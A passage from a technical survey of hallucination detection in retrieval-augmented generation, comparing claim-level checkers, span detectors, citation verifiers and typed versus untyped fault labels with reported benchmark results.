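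The second pass has a smaller effect. The free-trial example shows it rescuing a claim, but when the judge reads the full context, it seems to reject more previously approved claims than it rescues. On RAGTruth++, the second pass raised recall from 0.655 to 0.718 and left precision almost unchanged, so RT4CHART flagged more answers than before. On RAGTruth-Enhance, recall rose from 0.881 to 0.920, precision fell from 0.811 to 0.781, and F1 stayed at 0.845.

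Chunk size matters more. Precision on RAGTruth-Enhance was 0.636 with 15-sentence chunks and 0.772 with 25-sentence chunks, both with a 10-sentence overlap. Short chunks omit context that might explain an apparent conflict. There are also more of them, which gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, and a single false contradiction decides the combined verdict. A 60-sentence context yields four of the longer chunks or ten of the shorter ones. If the judge wrongly reported a contradiction in 2% of chunks, and its errors were independent, a sound claim would fail the first pass 8% of the time with four chunks and 18% with ten.

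The full method costs about one cent per answer with GPT-4o mini. Yu and colleagues recommend it for audits after a change to the prompt, the search step or the model. They also describe two recurring errors. RT4CHART can miss a change in certainty, such as a tentative statement restated as fact, and it can flag sound answers when the context repeats or contradicts itself.

### From claims back to characters

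RT4CHART's spans have much lower precision than its verdicts on whole answers, probably because the spans are long. Each claim is linked to the sentence it came from, so when a claim fails, RT4CHART often marks the entire sentence. The free-trial answer has 216 characters, and the three faulty claims take up 100 of them. Marking the whole sentence would find every fault, but precision would be only 0.46.

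LettuceDetect has the opposite problem, since the spans it flags are mostly right but it misses most of the faults. RT4CHART's lead of under six points in span-F1 on RAGTruth-Enhance therefore comes entirely from finding more faults.

Yu and colleagues also tried extracting the claims from the whole answer at once. This gave an answer-level F1 of 0.839, almost the same as the 0.844 from splitting by sentence, but the claims were no longer linked to individual sentences, so this version couldn't report spans.

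Marking the clause that contains the claim would help with the free-trial answer. It would help less with the returns answer, where only the "60" is wrong in the claim that customers can return items within 60 days. A claim has to be long enough to be judged on its own, so it can be longer than a good span, which is as short as possible. A program could ask the judge to quote the words that make a failed claim wrong, but it would then have to handle inexact quotations.

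### Smaller units: roles, names and numbers

Elchafei and Abu-Elkheir (2025), in *Hallucination Detectives at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, start with smaller units, which their system finds using *semantic role labelling*. This divides a sentence into an action and the phrases describing who did it, to what, when and where. Given an answer that Petra van Staveren won a silver medal at the 2008 Summer Olympics, the system separates "won", her name, "a silver medal" and the phrase about the Olympics.

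An entailment model, trained to decide whether one text follows from another, compares each phrase with a reference text. The system then combines its output with the confidence of the model that wrote the answer:

$$\text{score}=\alpha\cdot\text{entailment}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{confidence}$$

A phrase that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucinated span. In a worked example, the phrase "in the 2008 Summer Olympics in Beijing, China" has an entailment probability of 0.011 and a confidence of 0.111. Its reported score of 0.051 implies that $\alpha$ is 0.6.

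These spans are shorter than sentences, but a phrase such as "a silver medal" becomes a claim that can be true or false only when it includes who won the medal and when. An entailment model given only the phrase lacks those details. On Mu-SHROOM, the system's mean IoU was 0.358 in English and at most 0.28 in Arabic.

A more serious weakness is that GPT-4 writes the reference text from memory, so the system measures agreement with GPT-4, not support by retrieved documents. Elchafei and Abu-Elkheir report that GPT-4 confirmed 83% of the English spans, but this is weak evidence because the same model supplied the reference. In *RaggedyFive at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Heerema, Krooneman and colleagues (2025) instead retrieved text for an entailment model and found that including it noticeably improved performance.

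*Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes a method that checks names, numbers and noun phrases. For each one, a program selects a passage of the context and measures how well the words match, how similar the meanings are, and whether the numbers agree. If $N(s)$ and $N(e)$ are the sets of numbers in the answer's phrase and in the evidence, the agreement is

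$$\frac{|N(s)\cap N(e)|}{|N(s)\cup N(e)|}$$

This measure is 0 for "60" in the returns answer, because the policy line contains only 30 and 4 (the section number). But a correct "30" would score only 0.5, because the 4 also counts in the denominator. A correct number therefore scores lower when other numbers appear near it.

To expose accidental matches, the method also tests whether the support survives small changes, such as removing punctuation or dropping the best-matching passage. But dropping that passage could penalise a fact that the documents state only once, such as the returns window in the policy.

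On RAGTruth, the method has an AUROC of 0.879 for whole answers with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, compared with 0.846 for the best competitor. These results come from a model fine-tuned to imitate the checks. They don't measure how accurate the checks are on their own, or how well the method locates a wrong name.

Similarity of meaning is a particularly poor substitute for support. In *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Shen (2026) linked each answer sentence to every retrieved passage with a similar enough embedding. On RAGTruth's questions, the share of sentences with at least one link had an AUROC of 0.589, only slightly better than guessing. In one case, GPT-4's unsupported answer about cleaning a laptop keyboard got a perfect score because its wording closely followed the passages.

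Shen also found that GPT-4's faulty answers scored higher on average than its sound ones, and concluded that hallucinations differ between families of models. The test set has only 146 GPT-4 answers, about six of them faulty, so that reversal could easily be due to chance. The weak result over all 875 answers is more reliable.

### References missing from an incomplete context

A missing name is weaker evidence of a fault than a conflicting number, because the name may appear in a part of the source that the system didn't fetch or that the software cut off. Cut-off text can also distort comparisons between systems. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compares answers based on retrieved passages with answers based on a wiki that a language model compiled. It reports that truncation affected the evidence for 128 of the RAG system's 132 cited claims and for none of the wiki's.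 A judge would have been stricter with the RAG system for a reason unrelated to its answers, so the final comparison used the full passages.

Code depends heavily on text outside the immediate context. A correct repair may call a method whose definition is in another file, or a function from an outside library. Kovács and colleagues therefore add the missing evidence before a detector sees the example, in a step they call *reference grounding*:

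- For names defined in the repository, a program follows the answer's references to the changed files and the modules they import, and adds the definitions to the context. It uses the repository as it stood just before the repair. Today's version may contain a method that somebody added later, or lack one that somebody has since renamed, so it could make an invented name look real or a correct name look invented.
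- For outside libraries, the program looks up each imported name in Context7, an index of library documentation. It adds the *signature*, which gives the function's name and the arguments it accepts, along with notes on usage.

If an answer calls a method on the current object and that method comes from a class in another file, a detector without the file can't tell whether the method is real or made up. When the context includes the class definition, a missing name is much better evidence that the method doesn't exist.

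Kovács and colleagues don't report how much the added definitions improve detection, although the case for them is strong. They also don't describe matching the documentation to the library version the old repository used, so a function whose arguments have since changed could still cause errors.

The same approach should work for documents. A shop could add the list of section headings from its full returns policy to every prompt that contains part of the policy. The list would then show that "Section 9" is missing from the whole policy, not just from the excerpt. If no complete list is available, the detector should be able to return "could not check" as well as "found" and "not found".

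### Checking citations

A citation needs four checks: whether the cited work exists, whether the citation gives its details correctly, whether the system retrieved it, and whether it supports the sentence.

In a RAG system, checking whether the cited source is among the fetched documents takes the least work and should usually come first. If it isn't, the reference is fabricated in the sense used here, even if the source exists. An outside search can then show whether the model made up the source or reproduced a real one from its training, which may matter to whoever corrects the answer. Most research on invented citations concerns web research and academic reference lists, where there is often no list of fetched documents and a checker has to search.

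*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether the web addresses in answers from ten models and research agents worked. Between 5.4% and 18.5% didn't, depending on the system. The researchers then searched for each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted an address as invented if the archive had no copy, which gave rates of 3.0% to 13.3%. Dead pages with an archived copy had probably gone offline.

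Rao and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, but a real page that the archive never copied would count as invented, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

They also gave three models a tool, urlhealth, that performs both checks while the model writes. The share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also gives 1.8% as GPT-5.1's rate of invented addresses, which isn't fully consistent with these figures. The tool couldn't classify 10–20% of addresses, often because the site blocked automated visits. A sample suggested that 89% of these were real. The improvement is still large, and the check takes few enough resources to be worth running on any system that cites web pages.

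False alarms are the main difficulty in checking whether a publication exists as cited. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five checkers on 104 references from three documents, after verifying every reference by hand. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 problematic references but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 problematic references. The checker with the most false alarms flagged 53 sound references. The test is small, and one document supplied 26 of the 33 problematic references, but false-alarm rates of 28% to 75% are too high for these limitations to explain.

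Some false alarms come from errors in extracting references from PDF files. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced to a source. That November, İlter published a corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), using references taken from the papers' source files, and found 13 fabrications among 9,012, or 0.14%. The original program had joined identifiers to the text that followed them and extracted no citations from 16 papers.

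Nine of the 13 fabrications mixed details from real publications with invented ones. One gave the correct preprint number for the Self-Refine paper but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. A program that only checks whether the number leads to a paper would accept it. Comparing authors should have exposed such cases, but İlter's automatic comparison flagged only two of the nine. Finding the other seven required reading the entries.

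*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) provides a larger test, with 2,526 references and 14 types of fault, from invented identifiers to swapped authors. The table shows results on its main development set. The last column is calculated for a collection with 2% faulty references, which Kim and colleagues consider a realistic rate for a conference.

| Checker | Faulty references flagged | Correct references flagged | Flags that would be right at 2% |
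|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the identifier only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| bibtex-updater (fixed rules) | 82.0% | 5.1% | 25% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

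Database searches helped GPT-5.1 find more faults but didn't reduce its false alarms. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, even though each database lacks many real papers. This is the same mistake as treating a shortened context as complete. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if several databases lack it or its details conflict with a record.

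The two-stage checker in the last row follows that advice. Fixed rules settle the clear cases, and only uncertain ones go to a language model that can search. Its results are probably optimistic, because Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark. On a second set of references, its false-alarm rate was 5.8%. If only 0.14% of references were fabricated, as in İlter's corpus, fewer than one in 25 of its flags would be correct even at the lower false-alarm rate of 3.7%, so a person would have to check each flag before accusing an author.

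CiteTracer, described in *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), compares a reference field by field and has a "potential" category for doubtful cases. It detected 97.1% of 957 fabricated citations from papers that conferences had rejected. That set contains no correct references, so it can't be used to measure how often CiteTracer raises false alarms on real papers.

A working link to a real page is poor evidence that the page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with web citations, then fetched the cited pages and used a language model to judge whether they supported the claims. For 12 of the models, more than 94% of links worked. The share of citations whose page supported the claim ranged from 24.4% for OSS-120B to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.4 at 47.7%.

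As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Almost all of the links still worked and led to pages on the right topic.

Strict scoring probably lowers these figures. A citation at the end of a passage counts for all the uncited sentences before it, though it may apply only to the last. The judge also fails any claim it is uncertain about. But these rules don't obviously explain why support fell so sharply with more searching.

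A RAG system can use the claim-splitting method for this check, comparing each claim with the document it cites instead of the whole context. This shows whether the document supports the claim, but not whether the model used it. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) points out that a model may answer from memory and then attach a passage that happens to fit. Such a citation is good enough for a reader who wants to verify the answer, but it is less reassuring to an operator, because the next answer from memory may have no passage that fits.

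## Assigning the right type

RT4CHART assigns types while it checks claims, because its judge labels each failed claim as either contradicted by the context or merely unsupported by it. A detector that marks passages can assign types in two ways. A *joint* model outputs each span with its type, while a *cascade* first finds the spans and then passes each one to a separate classifier. Kovács and colleagues built one of each and tested both on the same 10,698 answers.

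### One model or two

The joint model is LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B, the generative detector, which writes a category and subcategory after each quotation. The cascade runs the unchanged token classifier first, then uses a small added component to score each span against a description of every category.

| | Joint model | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Span-F1, ignoring types | 0.689 | 0.642 |
| Span-F1 with the category right | 0.585 | 0.461 |
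| Correctly located characters with the right category | 85% | 72% |
| Span-F1 with the subcategory right | 0.468 | 0.315 |
| Correctly located characters with the right subcategory | 68% | 49% |

I calculated the percentages by dividing each typed score by the untyped one (0.585/0.689 ≈ 85% for the joint model's categories). They are estimates because the division is exact only if the scores are pooled over all answers, and Kovács and colleagues don't say whether theirs are.

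When the cascade's classifier receives gold spans, it picks the right category 82% of the time and the right subcategory 64% of the time. Both figures are lower in real use, although the comparison isn't strict because accuracy on gold spans counts spans and the table counts characters. A drop is expected because the classifier then receives whatever the token classifier marked, including spans with the wrong boundaries. If the token classifier joins a wrong date to an adjacent invented detail, no single category is right for the whole span. Accuracy on gold spans is therefore a poor guide to how a cascade will perform.

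The joint model leads by 0.124 when the score includes categories. If the cascade had typed its characters as accurately as the joint model did, it would have scored about 0.642 × 0.85, or 0.545. So roughly two-thirds of the gap comes from the cascade's worse typing and one-third from its worse detection. The joint model has 2 billion parameters and the cascade's token classifier has 307 million, so the gap doesn't prove that cascades are a bad design. Running the same classifier on the joint model's spans would be a fairer test.

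The cascade also takes less compute to run, and adding types can't make its spans worse because the token classifier doesn't change. A team might be able to change the categories by rewriting their descriptions, although Kovács and colleagues didn't test this.

The 85% is hard to judge because Kovács and colleagues don't report what a detector would score by giving every span the most common category. PsiloQA, which supplies 27% of the test answers, has no categories of its own, and the paper doesn't explain how its spans got them. If a fixed rule gave them all the same category, the detector could have learned to recognise PsiloQA's style and get those categories right without comparing the answers with their sources. In the newly built examples, the gold category is the one the error-inserting model was told to produce. Natural errors are less likely to fit a category so neatly.

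### Detection, typing and correction together

HAD, the detector from Xu and colleagues, also writes a corrected answer. In one example, a user asks for three types of pre-trained language model and gets "BERT, GPT-2, and TF-IDF". TF-IDF is a word-counting formula, not a pre-trained model. In one pass, HAD labels this a factual recall error, marks "TF-IDF" and replaces it with "RoBERTa".

The 14-billion-parameter version reached a span F1 of 76.0 and a correction F1 of 78.0, both counted over words. Xu and colleagues also report that it correctly labeled 83.1% of the 2,248 test outputs, compared with 40.3% for GPT-4o. The labels were the 11 fault types and "no hallucination".

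The 83.1% doesn't match their own results for each type. Multiplying each type's recall by its number of examples gives 76% overall. Half of the outputs are clean, and HAD does better on those, so the same calculation gives only 66% for the faulty outputs. The differences between types are large:

| Type | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseless information | 86.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 |
| Fabricated entity | 90.2 | 74.3 | 81.5 |
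| Contradiction with input content | 81.9 | 63.3 | 71.4 |
| Factual recall error | 41.2 | 31.8 | 35.9 |
| Factual inference error | 69.2 | 16.7 | 26.9 |

HAD often lacks the knowledge to recognise factual errors. Adding retrieved Wikipedia passages to the input raised F1 on factual inference errors from 26.9 to 52.2, but barely changed F1 on recall errors. A RAG detector always has documents to compare against, so its results should depend less on what it memorised in training.

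One person reviewed 110 of the corrections and accepted 96 (87.3%). The sample included only cases where HAD had identified the type correctly, so this review didn't test whether a wrong type leads to a bad correction. HAD also marks only one span per output, so it could repair at most one of the three faults in the returns answer unless a program first split the answer into smaller pieces.

### Rewarding the right type

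HAD and LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B learned types by imitating labelled examples. Reinforcement learning needs a reward instead, and the rewards in RL4HS and SOPO depend only on the position of the spans. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluScope*, added a reward for types when they trained a detector for answers about images. If the output has a valid format, its reward is

$$R=0.7\,r_{\text{det}}+0.3\,r_{\text{type}},\qquad r_{\text{type}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{(p,g)}\text{IoU}(p,g)\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{types match}]$$

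Here $m$ is the number of gold spans, and the sum runs over pairs of a predicted span $p$ and its matching gold span $g$. The detection reward $r_{\text{det}}$ depends on how well the predicted spans overlap the gold spans and on whether the number of predicted spans is right.

The detector in the earlier example marks "within 60 days" as a contradiction and "Section 9" as an unsupported addition. If each word is one token, the first span has an IoU of 1/3 with the gold "60", so its correct type adds 0.3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 0.03, to the reward. Marking "60" alone would have raised that to 0.10. "Section 9" has perfect boundaries but the wrong type, so it adds nothing, whereas the right type would have added 0.10. The model gets no reward for guessing the types of passages it hasn't located, and a correct type adds more when the marked span matches the gold span more closely.

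This reward may also improve detection. Without it, the average detection score on four test sets fell from 64.03 to 61.28, mostly because the score on geometry problems fell from 74.65 to 65.22. On the other three sets, the average loss was about 0.5 points, and the score rose on one of them. Jin and colleagues give one result per version, so this is weak evidence that learning types helps a model find faults, and weaker still for text documents. It does suggest that a model can learn to assign types without getting worse at detection.

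### What an untyped score leaves out

A detector can miss most faults of one kind and still have a good overall score if that kind is rare. For example, *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* describes a detector that hides each word and looks for a match in the context. Across RAGTruth's questions and summaries, the detector found 75.8% of the characters in evident baseless spans but only 15.8% of those in evident conflicts.

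In question answering, conflicts make up 2,349 of the 31,335 hallucinated characters, or 7.5%. The detector's overall recall there is 82.7%, although it found only about one conflicting character in seven. Its span-F1 is 54.8, and these counts make it possible to estimate how that score would change:

| Change to the detector | Approximate span-F1 |
|---|---|
| It finds no conflicts at all | 54 |
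| No change | 55 |
| It finds conflicts as often as baseless spans, with no new false alarms | 57 |

Fixing the detector's worst weakness would raise its score by less than three points. A detector that was perfect on baseless text but never flagged a conflict would still score 96. Span-F1 on these questions therefore barely reflects whether a detector can catch a wrong number.

The problem is easier to see in summaries, where conflicts make up 34% of the hallucinated characters and the detector's overall recall is only 38.0%. The different mix of hallucination types explains only part of the lower recall, because recall on baseless spans is also much lower in summaries, at 49% compared with 88%.

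In another example, Yu and colleagues report that RT4CHART reaches an answer-level F1 of 0.845 on RAGTruth-Enhance for deciding whether an answer has any fault, but only 0.496 for deciding whether it has a contradiction, with a precision of 62.9% and a recall of 40.9%. A single GPT-4o mini prompt scored 0.332 on contradictions. Since RT4CHART flagged 92% of all faulty answers, it probably flagged many of the contradictory ones for some other reason, such as calling the contradiction baseless. This would matter little to an operator who withholds every flagged answer, but one who sends only answers labeled contradictory to a reviewer would miss most of the contradictory answers.

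An overall score can also hide an improvement. RT4CHART's second pass, in which the judge rereads the full context, left answer-level F1 on RAGTruth-Enhance unchanged but raised F1 on baseless content by 0.205. A team looking only at the overall score might have removed the second pass to save money.

A breakdown by type can mislead if it mixes tasks. The detectors that Niu and colleagues tested caught evident faults more often than subtle ones, whereas the word-hiding detector has slightly higher combined recall on subtle faults (82.9% for baseless spans and 18.3% for conflicts). But most subtle baseless text in that test is in question answering, where the detector has high recall on baseless text generally.

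Many tests make such breakdowns impossible. Huang and Lane reduced the labels in SHAM-Bench to plain spans, although several of its source datasets came with types or severity levels. When they wanted to know what GPT-5-mini had missed, they had GPT-5.4 sort the 2,524 gold spans that it hadn't touched:

| Category given by GPT-5.4 | Share of missed spans |
|---|---|
| Labelling error (the span was not really at fault) | 64% |
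| Overgeneralisation | 14% |
| Unsupported detail | 11% |
| Misattribution | 7% |
| Subjective language | 3% |

If the sorting is right, the real misses were mostly subtle additions and changes of scope. But GPT-5.4 comes from the same family as the detector whose misses it sorted, and no person verified its choices. The 64% figure in particular needs a human check before anyone relies on it. RAGTruth's missing labels wouldn't explain that figure, because it covers passages that annotators did mark.

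Recall by type can be measured even if the detector doesn't predict types, as long as the gold spans are labeled with them. Yamada and Arase tested their untyped detector this way. Precision by type requires a detector that predicts types, because a false alarm has no gold span from which to take a type. An operator who wants to know how often a reported contradiction is a real one therefore needs a typed detector.

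### Why contradictions are hard to find

A program that looks for words or ideas missing from the context can detect unsupported additions, because they bring in new material. It may miss a contradiction, which usually appears in a sentence that otherwise follows the source closely and may contain nothing new.

One RAGTruth answer compares two American employment laws, the FEHA and the ADA. The retrieved passage says that the ADA applies to private employers with four to fifteen employees and that the FEHA affects more. The answer applies the four-to-fifteen range to the FEHA instead and says that the ADA applies to employers with twenty or more. Yamada and Arase's detector matched "twenty" to "four" with a confidence of 0.471, well below its threshold, so it flagged the word. A search for words missing from the source would also find "twenty", but it would miss "four to fifteen", which is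 just as wrong in the answer, because all of those words are in the source.

Kaman (2026), in *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion*, calls most of RAGTruth's hallucinations wrong combinations of right words. That description fits the range given to the wrong law better than it fits an invented delivery service, but baseless content is the more common kind in RAGTruth. Kaman's detector checks *links*, pairs of content words close together in a sentence's grammar. In "The fire was extinguished by the crew", every word may come from the source even if somebody else put out the fire, so the detector needs to check the link between "extinguished" and "crew".

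The detector combines the answering model's confidence in its words, an entailment model's comparison of each sentence with the source, and agreement with ten new answers to the same prompt. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing faulty links from correct ones.

| Method | Evident conflicts | Subtle baseless content |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment against the source | 0.666 | 0.806 |
| Agreement with new answers | 0.735 | about 0.18 below the combined detector |
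| Combined detector | 0.731 | below 0.806 |

Entailment models are surprisingly weak at detecting contradictions, given that they have a label for them. This is probably because they classify whole sentences, and one wrong number may barely affect the result for a sentence that otherwise matches the source. Generating the answer again reveals some of these mistakes, because the answering model may get the number right the next time. It is less useful for subtle additions, because the model tends to invent the same detail repeatedly. A team that knew which type of error its detector missed could choose a second check accordingly.

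Kaman also tries to infer the type from the entailment model's output without any training on types. The method turns the model's probabilities for entailment ($e$) and contradiction ($c$) into three quantities that add up to 1:

$$\text{belief}=\frac{10e}{10e+10c+2},\qquad \text{disbelief}=\frac{10c}{10e+10c+2},\qquad \text{uncertainty}=\frac{2}{10e+10c+2}$$

Suppose $e$ and $c$ are both 0.05 for one sentence and both 0.4 for another. A single score that splits the uncertainty evenly is 0.5 for both sentences, but the uncertainty is 0.67 for the first, where the model found almost nothing relevant, and 0.20 for the second, where it found conflicting signs.

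Among faulty links, low uncertainty distinguished contradictions from invented content with an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.602 for the single risk score. Given one contradicted link and one invented link, the uncertainty method would still mix them up about 30% of the time.

Kaman suggests treating high disbelief as a sign of contradiction, but the averages don't support this:

| Links | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
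|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Contradicted | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Invented | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.57 |

Disbelief, calculated as 1 minus the sum of the other two columns, is slightly higher for invented links than for contradicted ones. Contradicted links look more like correct text than invented ones do, which makes them hard to detect.

### Whether typing is worth the errors

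The main objection to types is that they overlap and give a detector another way to be wrong, as the joint model's lower typed scores show. Some of these errors will be in cases where careful people would also disagree.

A wrong type doesn't change a span's location, so an operator who only wants to highlight doubtful passages can ignore the type field and still get the full 0.689. However, learning types could have made the detector worse at finding faults. Kovács and colleagues don't report a version of their joint model trained without types, so their results don't rule this out.

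Xu and colleagues come closest to that comparison. They trained a second 14-billion-parameter model on the same data to give only a yes-or-no verdict. On their own test set, the typed model was slightly more accurate (89.1% against 87.8%). On outside tests the results were mixed:

| Test | Typed model | Yes-or-no model |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, dialogue | 82.3 | 82.2 |
| HaluEval, general requests | 79.9 | 76.6 |
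| HaluEval, questions | 86.7 | 92.4 |
| HaluEval, summaries | 81.4 | 84.6 |
| FactCHD, factual claims | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| FaithBench, summaries | 51.9 | 57.7 |

The scores are accuracy for HaluEval, F1 for FactCHD and balanced accuracy for FaithBench. The yes-or-no model scored higher than the typed model on both summary tests, which resemble RAG because the answer has to follow a supplied document. The typed model also had to write spans and corrections, so assigning types may not be the cause of its lower scores. Still, a team that needs only a verdict on each answer should also test a yes-or-no detector.

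Type labels are most clearly worth adding to the test set. A few hundred typed gold spans would show whether the team's detector, whichever it uses, is poor at finding one type, such as conflicts. Typed output is worth having when software or reviewers will treat the categories differently, and some mistakes then matter much more than others.

Labelling a contradiction as an unsupported addition is probably the most harmful mistake. An operator may tolerate additions because many of them are true. If the detector labels "60" an addition, such an operator will let the wrong returns window through, even though the context has the right one. The opposite mistake can also do harm. If the detector labels "shipping is free" a contradiction, a correction step will look for the true shipping price, which the context doesn't contain, and may invent one.

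Labeling a fabricated reference such as "Section 9" as an unsupported addition could mean that nobody checks whether the section exists. In code, the same mistake could leave a call to a missing method undetected until the program fails. Confusing a fabricated reference with a contradiction usually matters less, since comparing the name with the source would expose the error either way. Confusing "claim" with "elaboration" hardly matters, so the low subcategory score is a minor concern for most operators.

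A category-gated score penalizes all wrong categories equally. A *confusion matrix*, which counts how often each true type receives each predicted type, would show how many of the errors are serious. Kovács and colleagues don't publish one for their detectors, but Xu and colleagues do for HAD. Of 150 contradictions with the input, HAD labelled six as baseless information and 20 as free of hallucination, so missing contradictions is a bigger problem for this detector than mistaking them for baseless information.

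## Acting on the flags

Once a detector has flagged a passage, a system can highlight it, delete it, rewrite it from the evidence, fetch more documents, withhold the answer or send it to a person. The best choice depends partly on the type of fault, because the context usually contains the right value when a passage contradicts it, but has nothing to compare with an unsupported addition.

| Type | First action | If that doesn't settle it |
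|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Rewrite the passage from the conflicting evidence | Send it to a person, especially if the documents disagree |
| Fabricated reference | Search for the name in the complete source or library | Replace it with a reference the system did fetch, or remove it |
| Unsupported addition | Fetch documents about the claim | Remove a side detail; decline to answer if the claim was the main point |

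In the returns answer, a rewriting step could change "60" to "30". A list of the full policy's headings would show whether Section 9 exists. For free shipping, the system could fetch the shop's delivery page and keep the claim if the page confirms it.

Deleting only the flagged spans rarely leaves usable text. Without its three faulty spans, the returns answer reads "You can return items within days with a receipt, as states, and." Code has the same problem. In an example from Kovács and colleagues, the span covers only the invented name in `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)`, and the line won't run without a name there. A language model or a person therefore has to repair the surrounding text as well.

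Declining to answer makes sense only when the documents don't contain the answer. *K-FinHallu* treats refusing an answerable question as an error, just like answering an unanswerable one, and reports both errors in a deployed financial service. If only the "60" is wrong, the policy still contains the answer to the customer's question, so refusing would be unhelpful.

Most of this table is based on reasoning, but there is some evidence for fetching documents. When Xu and colleagues added a retrieved Wikipedia paragraph to their detector's input, its F1 rose from 81.5 to 98.0 on fabricated entities and from 70.5 to 87.9 on unconfirmable claims about real things. The experiment did not test whether a system's final answers improved.

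### Choosing between two answers

In 2024, Niu and colleagues tested a way to use flags that ignores their types. For each of 450 test inputs, they used their fine-tuned Llama 2 detector to choose between answers from two models with similar hallucination rates.

| Models | Rule for choosing | Inputs with an answer | Chosen answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B | Random | 450 | 52.4% |
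| | Fewer flagged spans | 450 | 41.1% |
| | No flagged spans | 328 | 19.3% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Random | 450 | 9.8% |
| | Fewer flagged spans | 450 | 5.6% |
| | No flagged spans | 448 | 4.8% |

For the weaker pair, choosing the answer with fewer flags cut the hallucination rate by 21.6%, and requiring the answer to have no flags cut it by 63.2%. For the stronger pair, the reductions were 42.9% and 51.0%.

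The larger reduction for the weaker pair comes almost entirely from leaving 122 inputs unanswered. Both rules select an unflagged answer whenever there is at least one. Choosing the answer with fewer flags left about 185 faulty answers, while requiring an answer with no flags left about 63. That difference of 122 means nearly every answer the stricter rule withheld must have been faulty, though random choices between two unflagged answers make this slightly inexact. The experiment is better evidence for withholding answers than for choosing between them.

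These models are from 2023, and the same annotators labeled the detector's training data and judged which answers were faulty. Those annotators missed many faults, so the chosen answers were probably less reliable than they appear in the table.

### Correcting the marked passage

Telling a model where the faults in its answer are may help it revise the answer, but the evidence is limited. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, a model revised its answers after either a general warning or feedback that marked the suspect tokens. People found hallucinations in 62.2% of the revised answers after the general warning and in 55.6% after the marked feedback. By the detector's count, the warning repaired 29 of 450 answers and the marked feedback repaired 36. The difference of seven answers could be due to chance, and the detector's count is unreliable for revisions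 prompted by its own flags, because the model may have reworded a fault so that the detector no longer recognises it.

Neither kind of feedback named the type of fault. Xu and colleagues come closer to testing whether types help, because their yes-or-no model also marks spans and writes corrections. It beat the typed model at both tasks, with a span F1 of 78.7 against 76.0 and a correction F1 of 81.9 against 78.0. On this test, learning 11 types didn't help the model correct errors and may have made its corrections slightly worse.

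Each faulty answer in the test had one inserted error, and the correction score appears to compare all the words of the corrected answer with the original. A model could therefore score high without fixing the error. In the example about pre-trained language models, a faulty answer left unchanged would still match 13 of 14 words. Types should be most useful when each has its own correction procedure, such as fetching documents for an addition, but the typed model had no such procedures.

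FAVA, the detector from Mishra and colleagues that edits the errors it finds, scored 66.3 for correction on the same test, compared with 62.9 for GPT-4o. Its span-F1 was only 36.6, so much of its correction score probably came from words it left unchanged. FAVA's design relies on retrieved evidence, but Xu and colleagues gave it supporting documents only for summarization, so the comparison probably understates what it can do.

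To rewrite a contradiction, a system also has to find the right evidence. RT4CHART, the claim-by-claim checker, quotes the text that conflicts with each contradicted claim. Yu and colleagues compared these quotations with marked evidence, counting only contradictions the checker detected. The overlap had an F1 of 54.8%, compared with 35.7% for a single GPT-4o mini prompt. A rewriting step given only the quotation would often work from incomplete or irrelevant text, so it should receive the full context too.

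### Sending flags to a person

A reviewer needs to see the relevant evidence as well as the flag. The detector described in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) can supply some of that evidence. It measures how much less likely a language model finds each sentence without the retrieved documents, and flags sentences whose likelihood barely changes. For the other sentences, it shows the passage whose removal lowers the likelihood most. Three annotators checked these passages for 120 supported sentences and found that 82.5% of the passages fully or partly supported their sentences.

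Types could similarly help reviewers by telling them what to look for. But Bouke didn't show annotators any types, and Xu et al. and Kovács et al. measured detectors, not reviewers. It's plausible that types save reviewers time, and a team could easily test this by hiding the type on half of the flags and comparing reviewers' speed and accuracy.

### How many flags are right

Flags are less often right where faults are rare, so a detector's precision on a benchmark can mislead an operator. On RAGTruth, the detector from *SOPO* has an answer-level precision of 88.0% and a recall of 81.9%. The recall figures for the three tasks are consistent with a test set of 2,700 answers, of which 943 (35%) are faulty. On that assumption, the detector wrongly flagged about 105 of the 1,757 clean answers, a false-alarm rate of 6.0%.

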